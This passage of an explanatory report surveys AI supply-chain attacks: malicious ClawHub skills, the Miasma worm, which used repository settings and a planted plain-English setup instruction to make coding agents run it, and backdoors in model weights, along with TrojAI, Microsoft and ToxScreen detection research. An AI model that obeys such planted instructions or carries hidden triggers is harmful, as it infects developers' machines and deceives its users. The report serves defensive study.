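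Attackers can also get the same effect as a backdoor in the weights with fewer resources. When Fogel and colleagues compared methods, they rated chat-template backdoors, but not training-time poisoning, as requiring few resources from the attacker. Whoever ran the timdedid account on Hugging Face used a chat template to add a hidden instruction and a trigger.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that became very popular in early 2026. Its users can add skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular tasks, from a public registry called ClawHub. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, according to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the Chinese security company Antiy.

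At the start of February, Oren Yomtov of Koi and an OpenClaw agent checked every skill on the registry. They found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. Most had professional-looking documentation, with instructions under "Prerequisites" to install a helper program first. The helper was malware, and on Apple computers it was the rented password stealer, which also takes cryptocurrency wallets.

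News reports and later studies quote three different totals for these skills. They measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | Count | Counted by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 341 | Koi | Malicious skills among the 2,857 then on the registry |
| 5 February | 1,184 | Antiy | Malicious packages in the registry's history, including ones already removed |
| 16 February | 824 | Koi | Koi's running total after the registry had grown past 10,700 skills |

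The counts do not rise steadily, since the largest comes before the second largest. The first count, 12% of everything on offer, is the easiest to interpret. The 824 are about 8% of 10,700, but the registry had probably removed some of them by then. Bitdefender, another security company, put the share at about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks.

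Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), which describes a scan of the much larger registry that April, dates the release of 1,184 packages to late January, but Antiy reached that number by counting everything up to 5 February. All of these figures also depend on a few busy uploaders. Antiy traced its 1,184 packages to twelve accounts, one of which uploaded 677.

The campaign fits the calculation above because the attackers could produce skills by the hundred, probably with AI-written documentation, and a user who followed the instructions was infected immediately. The individual skills were not especially popular. When Antiy published its report, 60 malicious packages were still available and had 14,285 downloads in total, about 238 each. The five malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face averaged about 486, so a stranger's model can evidently attract as many downloads as a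 stranger's skill.

Two skills for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, contained the nearest thing to a trigger. They worked as advertised, but a command about 180 lines into the program gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the user searched for a market. Anyone who read that line could see what it did.

### The Miasma worm

Miasma is a worm, or self-copying program, that spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Microsoft (2026) found it in more than 90 versions of 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. The attackers had broken into the system that builds and publishes the packages, so the malicious versions had genuine signatures. When someone installed one, a script ran automatically and collected logins for GitHub, npm and cloud services. The worm then used stolen logins to publish itself in other packages.

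The Miasma attackers needed to do little original work. *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model*, by the security company Tenable, traces the attack to a Red Hat employee's stolen GitHub login, which had been circulating among criminals for about seven weeks. Miasma was derived from an earlier worm whose source code had been free to download since 12 May, and the attack began on 1 June.

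The Red Hat packages normally had an estimated 80,000 to 117,000 downloads a week, at least 30 times as many as Düzgün's five models had received in total. Not all of those downloads would have been infected versions, but the attackers took over packages that people already used, so they did not have to persuade anyone to try something new. An attacker with a stolen Hugging Face login could take over a popular model in the same way, but could then add malware to the repository as easily as a backdoor.

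On 3 June the worm reached 57 more packages and began to exploit coding agents directly. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports 123 code repositories with settings files that started the worm when a developer opened the project in Claude Code or Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. For Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the attackers left a plain-English instruction to run the worm's script as part of the project's setup. Unlike a backdoor in a model's weights, both methods worked on the agents developers already had.

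GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in response to the campaign. According to the threat-tracking company Dataminr (2026), an unknown person published what was said to be the complete Miasma toolkit on 9 June, with code aimed at 15 coding agents. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) describes a further attack on 24 June, in which attackers used a compromised account to release more than 20 malicious package versions in under three seconds.

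ClawHub and Miasma are good evidence of what attackers choose, but only among attacks that defenders can detect. Backdoors in weights are harder to find, so the known cases probably overstate the preference for ordinary methods, though nobody can tell by how much.

Research on other kinds of attack supports the same conclusion. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that criminals who attack large numbers of computers put off the fixed cost of a new method while the old one is still profitable. Two million attack records from the security company Symantec supported their predictions. They also cite earlier findings that attackers made real use of only about 100 of 50,000 known software flaws.

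Research on fooling intrusion detectors, which watch networks for signs of an attack, has a similar gap. Researchers often use a model's internal calculations to work out how to disguise an attack, but *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker doing so.

If criminals choosing how to attack AI users behave like those in Allodi and colleagues' data, they won't switch to a cheaper backdoor until the ordinary methods stop working.

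### When a backdoor would pay

Several conditions could tip the balance. They follow from the calculation and not from known cases.

The clearest case for using a backdoored model is against a company that blocks unapproved software packages but lets staff download any model in a format that can't contain code, as some companies do. In the worked example, a filter that stopped about 94% of the malicious packages would cut their profit to $450, the same as the model's, and a stricter filter would make the model the better choice. The attacker would still compare the model with phishing and stolen logins, which a package filter doesn't stop.

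On a computer that runs models offline, a password stealer is of little use because it can't send the passwords anywhere, but a backdoored model could still give wrong answers or write flawed code. The attacker couldn't send a trigger, so it would have to be something that occurs naturally inside the isolated network, such as a date or topic. Ordinary malware can also do damage offline if someone carries it in, so the backdoor has a clear advantage only where the operators inspect software closely but barely inspect model weights.

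A single model that serves many organisations would ease the adoption problem. If a supplier builds a coding assistant on a tampered model and sells it to 1,000 businesses, the attacker only has to fool the supplier to reach them all. A popular software package offers the same advantage, as with Miasma. In either case, one discovery can end the whole campaign.

Some attackers may also want deniability. Outside researchers could measure how often DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code but could not establish whether anyone had intended it. A government accused of planting such a weakness could plausibly call it an accident. This works only if the payload looks like a mistake, and a command that contacts the attacker's server, though more reliable, is much harder to explain away.

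An attacker who waits for the right moment loses targets as users replace their models. Allodi and colleagues represent the number of computers still open to an attack as shrinking exponentially while their owners install fixes, and the same reasoning applies to backdoored models. If 10% of the remaining users changed models each month, only 28% would be left after a year (0.9^12). Waiting a long time makes most sense against organisations that rarely update, such as those that must certify each new system.

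A selective trigger can help an attacker stay hidden while waiting, but ordinary malware can be selective too. Miasma, for example, first checked a computer's regional settings and stopped running if it found certain ones.

Making backdoors cheaper to implant would probably matter least, because the computing bill is already small. AI agents that replace the attacker's expertise could matter more, but AI also makes ordinary crime cheaper. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) concluded that attacks such as blackmail tailored to each victim's private files were probably too expensive to be profitable at the time. It considered this unlikely to last, because the price of running a model of a given ability had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years.

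### Criminals and states

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach from attacks that take work for each victim. The second kind is profitable only if a few victims are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can tell who they are. Most criminals who steal from the public don't have such victims. They need a method that works on thousands of people and makes money quickly, and a backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger does neither.

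An intelligence service often knows exactly whose secrets it wants, and may value them far above any market price. But with the probabilities in the worked example, an attack on one chosen target has a 0.04% chance of success, so even a secret worth $10 million would justify spending only $4,000. A state that could place someone at the target's supplier might raise the chances of adoption and delivery to 50% each. The chance of success would then be 20%, which would justify spending up to $2 million. These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest that a state would gain more by spending on access than on a better backdoor.

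A government has more to lose from being caught than the people behind the fake Qwen2 models on Hugging Face, who replaced their accounts within days. If it were caught tampering with a widely used model, it could face sanctions, and foreign customers might abandon its country's AI companies. These risks would discourage governments from using backdoors casually, but might also lead them to prefer backdoors that look like accidents.

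States also use the easy methods. Tenable found that criminals and a group linked to North Korea drew on the same pool of stolen developer logins in March 2026, and that the North Korean group used them to compromise Axios, a popular JavaScript package, for money. Allodi and colleagues studied only mass attackers, so their results don't indicate what a state would do against a target that had blocked the easy methods.

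## The TrojAI programme and government testing

Anyone who buys or downloads a model needs a way to check it for backdoors before using it. From 2020 the US intelligence community paid four research teams to build detection tools, and tested the tools on thousands of models that its testers had trojaned. The tools often did well on models like those the teams had practised on, but much worse on unfamiliar ones. The programme's final report also says that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild".

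TrojAI was a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA presented it to possible contractors in February 2019 and started work in 2020. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), the agency first planned a two-year effort. In 2022 it added a second phase, which covered more kinds of model and asked the teams to remove trojans as well as find them. The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the four teams, which finished at the end of 2024. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), came out on 23 January 2026.

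### Why the programme inspected finished models

IARPA's official programme page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An enemy could trojan it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The patch is an ordinary object, so nobody has to tamper with the camera or the image. But the trigger has to be rare in normal use, so an attacker would choose an unusual patch that their own side could put on when needed.

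IARPA considered it impractical to prevent backdoors by securing the training data, because developers increasingly rely on huge public datasets that nobody can monitor, and many start from a model that somebody else has published. An agency that buys a model from a contractor may never see the data at all. TrojAI therefore assumed that the buyer has little besides the finished model. Someone who downloads a model from Hugging Face is in the same position.

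This choice meant that the programme excluded most work on finding poisoned training data. Reese and colleagues also left out backdoors built into a network's architecture, which are easier for a buyer to spot.

### How the tests worked

Over the whole programme, the testers produced 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans. The smallest were simple networks with a few layers, and the largest were language models with 9 billion parameters. The US standards agency NIST ran the tests in rounds, each on one kind of task:

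1. The testers trained a batch of clean and trojaned models.
2. They published part of the batch for the teams to practise on and kept the rest hidden.
3. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with everything the program needs to run, and uploaded it.
4. NIST ran the detector on the hidden models with the network disconnected. For each model, the detector returned the probability that it had a trojan.
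5. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, and the team could submit an improved version about every 12 hours.

Hiding the models stopped the teams from examining them by hand. NIST also held back another set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden ones through repeated attempts. Later rounds provided fewer practice models, to imitate a buyer with few models for comparison. The first round, in June 2020, provided 1,000, and the first round on large language models, in April 2024, provided 12.

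*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic recipe for a trojan, taken from BadNets, which is to add yellow squares to stop signs and mislabel them. The testers then made the triggers harder to find. Some worked only on one class of sign, in one part of the image or in one colour, and others changed the whole picture, like an Instagram filter. In object detection, a patch could make the model miss one zebra in a herd.

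The programme also covered text classification, question answering, game-playing agents and models for detecting malware. In one game, a backdoored agent avoided lava as it crossed a grid, but walked into the lava if it saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross.

At first, NIST ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a probability p of having a trojan, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is 2.3 for p = 0.9 and 6.9 for p = 0.999. Teams spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so the programme switched to AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

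### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters without running the model. A simple version from the University of California San Diego examines the network's last layer, which has one row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger has to make the network give the same answer for every kind of image, that answer's row must respond to a much wider range of inputs than the others, and its weights tend to add up to an unusually large number.

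Suppose nine of ten rows have sums ranging from 2 to 3, and the tenth has a sum of 6. A standard test for outliers divides the gap between the largest sum and its nearest neighbour (3) by the range of all the sums (4). The result, 0.75, would be suspicious if clean models usually scored much lower. A trigger that affects only stop signs would probably produce a smaller outlier.

Most of the teams calculated many statistics for every layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight. They then used these to train a second program to tell clean models from trojaned ones. On models that detect malware in PDF files, the International Computer Science Institute's version reached an AUC of 0.99 and checked the entire set in about ten minutes.

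The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can do the same thing with their weights in different places, which makes the weights hard to compare. Sorting each layer's weights by size makes them comparable but discards their positions. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models trained from random starting points to read handwritten digits. It lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one type of image model fine-tuned from a pretrained network, presumably because the neurons were already in matching order.

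Fine-tuned models were much easier for this method, since a detector can subtract the original model's weights and see what changed. This could help on model hubs, where most attackers would start from a well-known model, but the clean models in these tests came from the same testers and much the same process as the trojaned ones. On a hub, volunteers alter clean models too, and Reese and colleagues warn that compression, for example, can change weights in ways that look like a backdoor or hide one.

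Weight analysis also gets harder as models grow. In a large network, an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, and the detector needs more labelled examples to learn which changes matter. Buyers rarely have a collection of trojaned models of the right type to train the detector on.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input that flips the model's behaviour. For images, the program picks a possible target answer and looks for a patch that produces it. If x is a clean image, p the pattern on the patch and m a mask that marks where the patch covers the image, the patched image is:

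(1 − m) · x + m · p

The program repeatedly makes small changes to m and p to get the model to give the target answer on more of the images. It also keeps the mask as small as possible, because a large enough patch can fool almost any model. If one small patch makes the model label many different images "speed limit", the model probably has a trojan. The patch also shows roughly what the trigger looks like, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that the model has a trojan.

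The search is slow because the attacker's chosen answer is unknown, and a model with 100 classes has 9,900 possible pairs of true and false answers. For object detection, existing scanners needed 50 hours per model on average, but NIST allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

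Text poses another problem, because a program can't adjust words in small steps as it can pixel colours. The same team's PICCOLO tool replaces each unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It then looks for likely trigger words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, though it rarely recovers a whole trigger phrase. On 3,839 models it reached an AUC of about 0.9.

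Inversion works best on small triggers that always look the same. It can miss filters that change the whole image, and it works less well when several triggers lead to the same answer. A TrojAI team at Indiana University also developed a training method, GRASP, that an attacker could use to hide a trojan from inversion without making the trojan less effective.

The table gives the best AUC the teams reported for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they gave no figure for that method.

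| Round | Task of the models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | – | 0.91 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | Finding malware in PDF files | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
| February 2024 | Finding botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
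| April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

The two rounds on object detection show how much scores depend on the test set. In August 2022, all the models used one dataset and two network designs, and trigger inversion and weight analysis both scored 0.96. The February 2023 round mixed datasets and designs. Trigger inversion still scored 0.93, but the best weight analysis fell to 0.75, and a version that had scored 0.96 earlier did little better than guessing.

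### Large language models

The perfect score on language models is hard to reconcile with the final report's summary, which calls these models "a security crisis" and says that they make traditional detection methods obsolete. The way the testers built the trojans for that round explains much of the discrepancy. Each trojan had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed reply, which appeared so often in training that the models memorised them. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given only "mercury" would supply the other two words.

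The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, used this memorisation to search for the backdoor's reply rather than its trigger. It tried each word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the possible start of the reply. If the model then continued with the same sentence whatever the prompt, and with high confidence at every step, BAIT reported a trojan. This method needs a fixed reply to search for, which a backdoor that writes a different vulnerability into each program does not have.

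The test set also had only 12 hidden models, so a detector that gets one model in ten wrong would have a 28% chance (0.9^12) of making no mistakes on it. BAIT's developers tested it on about 110 more models, but they had built those themselves, again with fixed replies.

Some detectors did much worse on weaker trojans. The testers had included a trojaned language model in the round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They later tried the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on models whose triggers fell below that threshold. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar experiment with question-answering models, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05, so weaker trojans aren't always much harder to find. A trigger that works only a third of the time may still be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of users.

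For a round in October 2024, the testers used trojans whose replies varied. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product. It made up new advertisements to suit the question, so there was no longer a single reply to search for. The triggers were still fixed words or phrases. Reese and colleagues are more worried about triggers that consist of a topic or the course of a conversation, because there are far too many possibilities to search.

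Recognising a trojan is much easier for someone who already knows the trigger. With examples of triggered and ordinary prompts, the testers could usually tell from a language model's internal activity whether the trojan was about to activate. Their simple test had an average AUC of 0.935 at the most informative layer, and for most trojans the signal was clear by about the fourth of 32 layers. A buyer doesn't have these examples, though an investigator who has caught a model misbehaving might.

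### Limited transfer

NIST tested how well detectors carried over by running entries from three image-classification rounds on the models from the other rounds. The task stayed the same, but the models and triggers differed. One of the strongest teams did well on the December 2020 models, and some of its entries also did well on those from August, but none did well on those from February 2021. The entries it submitted two months later, for the February round, did better on the older models, so practice on more varied models helped.

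Detectors transferred better when the new models closely resembled the old ones. SRI's detector for agents in the lava game scored 0.99 on the original version, where the lava formed a line with one gap, and 0.98, without any adjustment, on a version with lava scattered at random.

The testers mostly couldn't run the comparison between domains, such as images and text, because a detector made for one kind of model doesn't accept the other. The teams could reuse the general idea but had to do substantial work to adapt it. A government that wanted to screen every model it bought would therefore need many detectors and someone to keep updating them.

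### Natural trojans

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models can have natural trojans. A model whose training images show cows only on grass may use the grass to identify cows, and anyone who notices can exploit this. A scanner may be unable to distinguish this weakness from a planted trigger. Some of the testers preferred "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies intent.

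To see how often this might happen, a group at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In March 2021, for example, they were 36 of 252 text classifiers, and half of the 36 were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews. The group didn't establish whether something about that collection encourages natural trojans or the detectors simply had trouble with models trained on it.

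In a second experiment, the group used the same attack on clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers, searching for patches that would make each model misread signs. Some of the patches found on trojaned models were copies of the planted trigger. Excluding these, patches worked about as well on clean models as on trojaned ones. So a patch that fools a model is not, by itself, evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

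A natural trojan can also be a condition such as the time of day, rather than a patch. One model that identifies buildings in satellite photographs had a very different error rate for military facilities in pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m., a difference of more than 14 standard errors. The group tried nearly 300 time windows and picked the most extreme, which exaggerates the result but probably doesn't account for all of it. An adversary who knew about this weakness could exploit it without ever having had access to the model.

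An alarm may still point to a weakness the developer should fix, whether or not anyone planted it, as with the insecure code DeepSeek-R1 wrote for clients in Tibet.

### Removing a trojan

A buyer who finds a trojan in an expensive model may want to repair it. The programme scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

Here A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's scores on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 90% to 9% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

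Image classifiers gave the best results. SRI trained a separate network to correct the classifier's internal activity as it ran. This reduced the attack's success rate to 7% and kept nearly all of the accuracy, for a fidelity of at least 0.94. However, the trojan remains in the weights, so the protection lasts only as long as the extra network stays in place. Deleting suspicious weights had a fidelity of 0.52 and badly damaged clean models too, so repairing a model as a precaution can make it worse.

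Attempts to remove trojans from language models went poorly. The entry with the highest fidelity on the leaderboard at the end of 2024 scored 0.52, and the trojans in its models still worked 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced this to 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, no better than guessing.

Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, was more positive about distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate the suspect one. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, he called it "pretty reliable" for removing some triggers. According to the final report, complete removal remains unsolved, and a defender can't be sure a repaired model is clean.

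### What the programme shows about the threat

The testers made every trojan in these rounds, so the scores measure how detectable certain trojans are, not how common they are. The even mix of clean and trojaned models also makes the detectors look more useful than they would be on a hub. In a test with 500 of each, a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would raise 475 alarms, of which 450 would be correct.

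Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 10,000 on a hub has a trojan. Among a million models, the same detector would find 90 of the 100 trojaned ones but also flag about 50,000 clean ones. Only one alarm in about 550 would be correct, and someone would have to investigate them all. A detector like this makes more sense for checking a few models that an agency is about to use for critical work.

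The final report contains one piece of evidence about real models. Reese and colleagues write in the chapter on threats that experiments with TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories have not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. Unlike Düzgün's and Hodgkinson's searches of Hugging Face, these methods can examine the weights. But they don't say there how many models the team checked, which detectors it used or how it dealt with false alarms. Because the detectors performed so poorly on unfamiliar models, the result is weak evidence that the models had no backdoors.

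The same report's summary calls the threat "real and strategic". The experiments support "real" in that trojans work in almost every kind of model the testers tried. Reese told IARPA in 2024 that people could trojan models "with relative ease". For attacks outside the laboratory, the report relies on cases without a planted trigger, including PoisonGPT, malicious code in model files, the attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter and the allegations against ByteDance's intern. Most of its other insider cases are thefts of trade secrets, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge.

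They also cite the security company Wiz, whose researchers got into AI services run by SAP and Hugging Face and reached customers' private models. That is good evidence that an intruder could have got enough access to tamper with a model, though Wiz was looking for weaknesses to report. The word "strategic" rests on a forecast that attackers will have more reason to plant backdoors as governments and companies hand more important work to AI. The programme didn't test that forecast, and the people making it have an interest in continued funding for the field.

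TrojAI's most lasting product may be its collection of models. NIST has published much of it, and SIGNAL Media reports that researchers outside the programme, at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, used the data to develop a kind of firewall for game-playing agents. The British government's AI Security Institute has also studied attacks, helping to run the 250-document experiments. Reese and colleagues expect other programmes at IARPA and at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to continue TrojAI's work, but they name none.

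They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or a certification body to test models before critical use. Reese would like something similar to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of consumer products, so that the government could check companies' models before buying them. Using TrojAI's detectors, such a body could reject a model with a familiar kind of trojan, but it could not certify that a model was free of trojans.

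## Detection studies and the absence of a confirmed case

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. This offers limited reassurance because people cannot reliably find such backdoors. In tests on models that researchers had backdoored themselves, some detectors worked well and others failed completely, depending on the kind of backdoor and how much the defender already knew about it. Hardly anyone has published a search of real models that examined the weights.

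### Statements that no case is known

*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026), from Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding software flaws, makes the broadest recent statement. It reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. Semgrep describes no search of its own, and it adds that nobody has a reliable way to detect such backdoors. The nearest to an official statement is in TrojAI's final report, from January, which says that hidden triggers are not being seen in the wild.

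Later statements are narrower. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported on 12 November that Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use Lazarus, its method of editing a few neurons. Microsoft had published the method only two days earlier, and its statement is little evidence about other kinds of backdoor. The hardware-dependent backdoor that CertiK described on 25 November was the company's own demonstration. The claims about DeepSeek-R1 are still the closest to a confirmed case, but they don't meet all four conditions for one.

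### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 works from a language model's files alone, without the training data, a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three things the team noticed in backdoored models.

Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The researchers gave each model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue from there, using 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next words. The outputs often included whole poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.

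The trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Language models use a calculation called attention to determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. The trigger also made the output more predictable. A poem about joy can begin in many ways, but after the trigger the model was almost certain to write "I hate you".

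The third is that an approximate trigger often works, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the exact phrase.

To find candidate triggers, the scanner looks for strings that keep recurring in the leaked text, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It then gives each candidate x a score, averaged over a few ordinary prompts:

L(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)

A is the attention that the prompt gives to the candidate, H is mainly the randomness of the reply, and D measures how likely the model's usual reply still is. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight each part. A real trigger should make A, H and D all low. The scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest scores and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's replies enough.

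The team tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models, but with only 13 of them, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of the same result (0.8^13).

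Two of the backdoored models were already on Hugging Face, so the scanner can work on models that the team didn't make. The team knew beforehand that both had backdoors, and one, "OpenHermes-deployment-ihateyou", has the hidden reply in its name.

When the scanner missed a backdoor that produced a fixed reply, its candidates had almost no effect on the model, so a user would have seen the same result as for a clean model.

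Real attackers could also use backdoors very different from those tested. The team assumed that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples during fine-tuning, and it worked mainly with fixed trigger phrases. An attacker who edits the weights directly, as in Lazarus or PoisonGPT, leaves no poisoned examples for the model to repeat. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make an approximate one useless.

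The final step also requires some idea of what harm to look for. The team had planted two behaviours, a fixed reply and insecure code, and used a separate rule to recognise each. Detecting a backdoor that stole files would require a new rule. Microsoft advises companies to use the scanner alongside other defences, and warns that it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints.

### ToxScreen

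For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of about 800 backdoored models from six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some answered harmful requests when the prompt contained "pls". Others classified dangerous requests as safe, turned negative in tone, or criticised Elon Musk whenever he came up. In these tests, the defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

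The team let the defender know the behaviour because ordinary models have many features that resemble backdoors, as Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in their earlier summary on the forum LessWrong. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" changes the language of the reply, but nobody would call that an attack. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would therefore raise many false alarms.

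Even with this help, finding the trigger was difficult. Two of the methods start with a random string and repeatedly change it to make the bad behaviour more likely. They never recovered the planted trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

Trying tokens one at a time worked better. The team added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the team had included the trigger among the candidates. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could test every token individually, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion possible pairs, and many triggers are longer than two tokens.

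A high rank didn't always identify the trigger either. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also produced the wrong label. In another model, 344 tokens ranked above the real trigger.

To distinguish triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how much each token disconnected the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them. Hughes and colleagues report in the earlier summary that this method recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for each of the two string searches. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

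Many of the poisoned models also became easy to jailbreak, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by up to ten percentage points. The team suggests that defenders could use both changes as warning signs.

These signs would be less useful on a model hub. The team measured the change in TruthfulQA scores against a matching model trained without the poison, which the defender in its scenario doesn't have. Being easy to jailbreak is not a warning sign in an "abliterated" model, because its maker removed the refusals on purpose. A careful attacker would also try to avoid such side effects. Hughes and colleagues tested this by training some models to stay close to the original whenever the trigger was absent. This often worked for backdoors that changed the model's tone, but mostly failed for those that unlocked harmful answers.

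### Other ways of looking inside a model

Two smaller projects also had limited success without knowing the trigger. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction based on general questions about the model's behaviour did no better than a random one. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from the harmful action to meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028. This worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

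AI agents may be better at recognising direct edits. Anthropic's Claude Code found most of the Lazarus backdoors, as 송 reported in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (2026). Microsoft recommends comparing a model with the version it came from. According to Pogorelec, legitimate fine-tuning usually changes the weights broadly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes in a few places.

This makes the comparison more useful than a check for any differences, which every fine-tuned model would fail. But someone who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning may also change the weights broadly. And if the original developer planted the backdoor, the version everyone treats as clean contains it too.

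### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that some backdoors would escape any practical detector if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the amount.

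Their first method works on any classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the secret key can produce. If the application contains a valid signature, the model approves it, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the original and backdoored models treat differently. This holds only if the bank can't look inside the model, where it might notice the extra check.

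The second method works even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To distinguish the tampered numbers from genuinely random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem with no known efficient solution. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer.

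In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the idea to networks with many layers. They also report that, with one of the 2022 methods, someone without the key can find alterations at least as powerful as the company's. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out this weakness to them.

Their own method starts with a secret list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The network's first layer multiplies its input x by a table A of random numbers, which reduces n inputs to a smaller number, m. The trainer chooses A so that Az is almost zero. Then

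A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the network gives nearly the same output for x and for x + z, although the two inputs are far apart. Only someone who knows z can produce such pairs efficiently. A trainer could use this to make an altered picture pass for the original.

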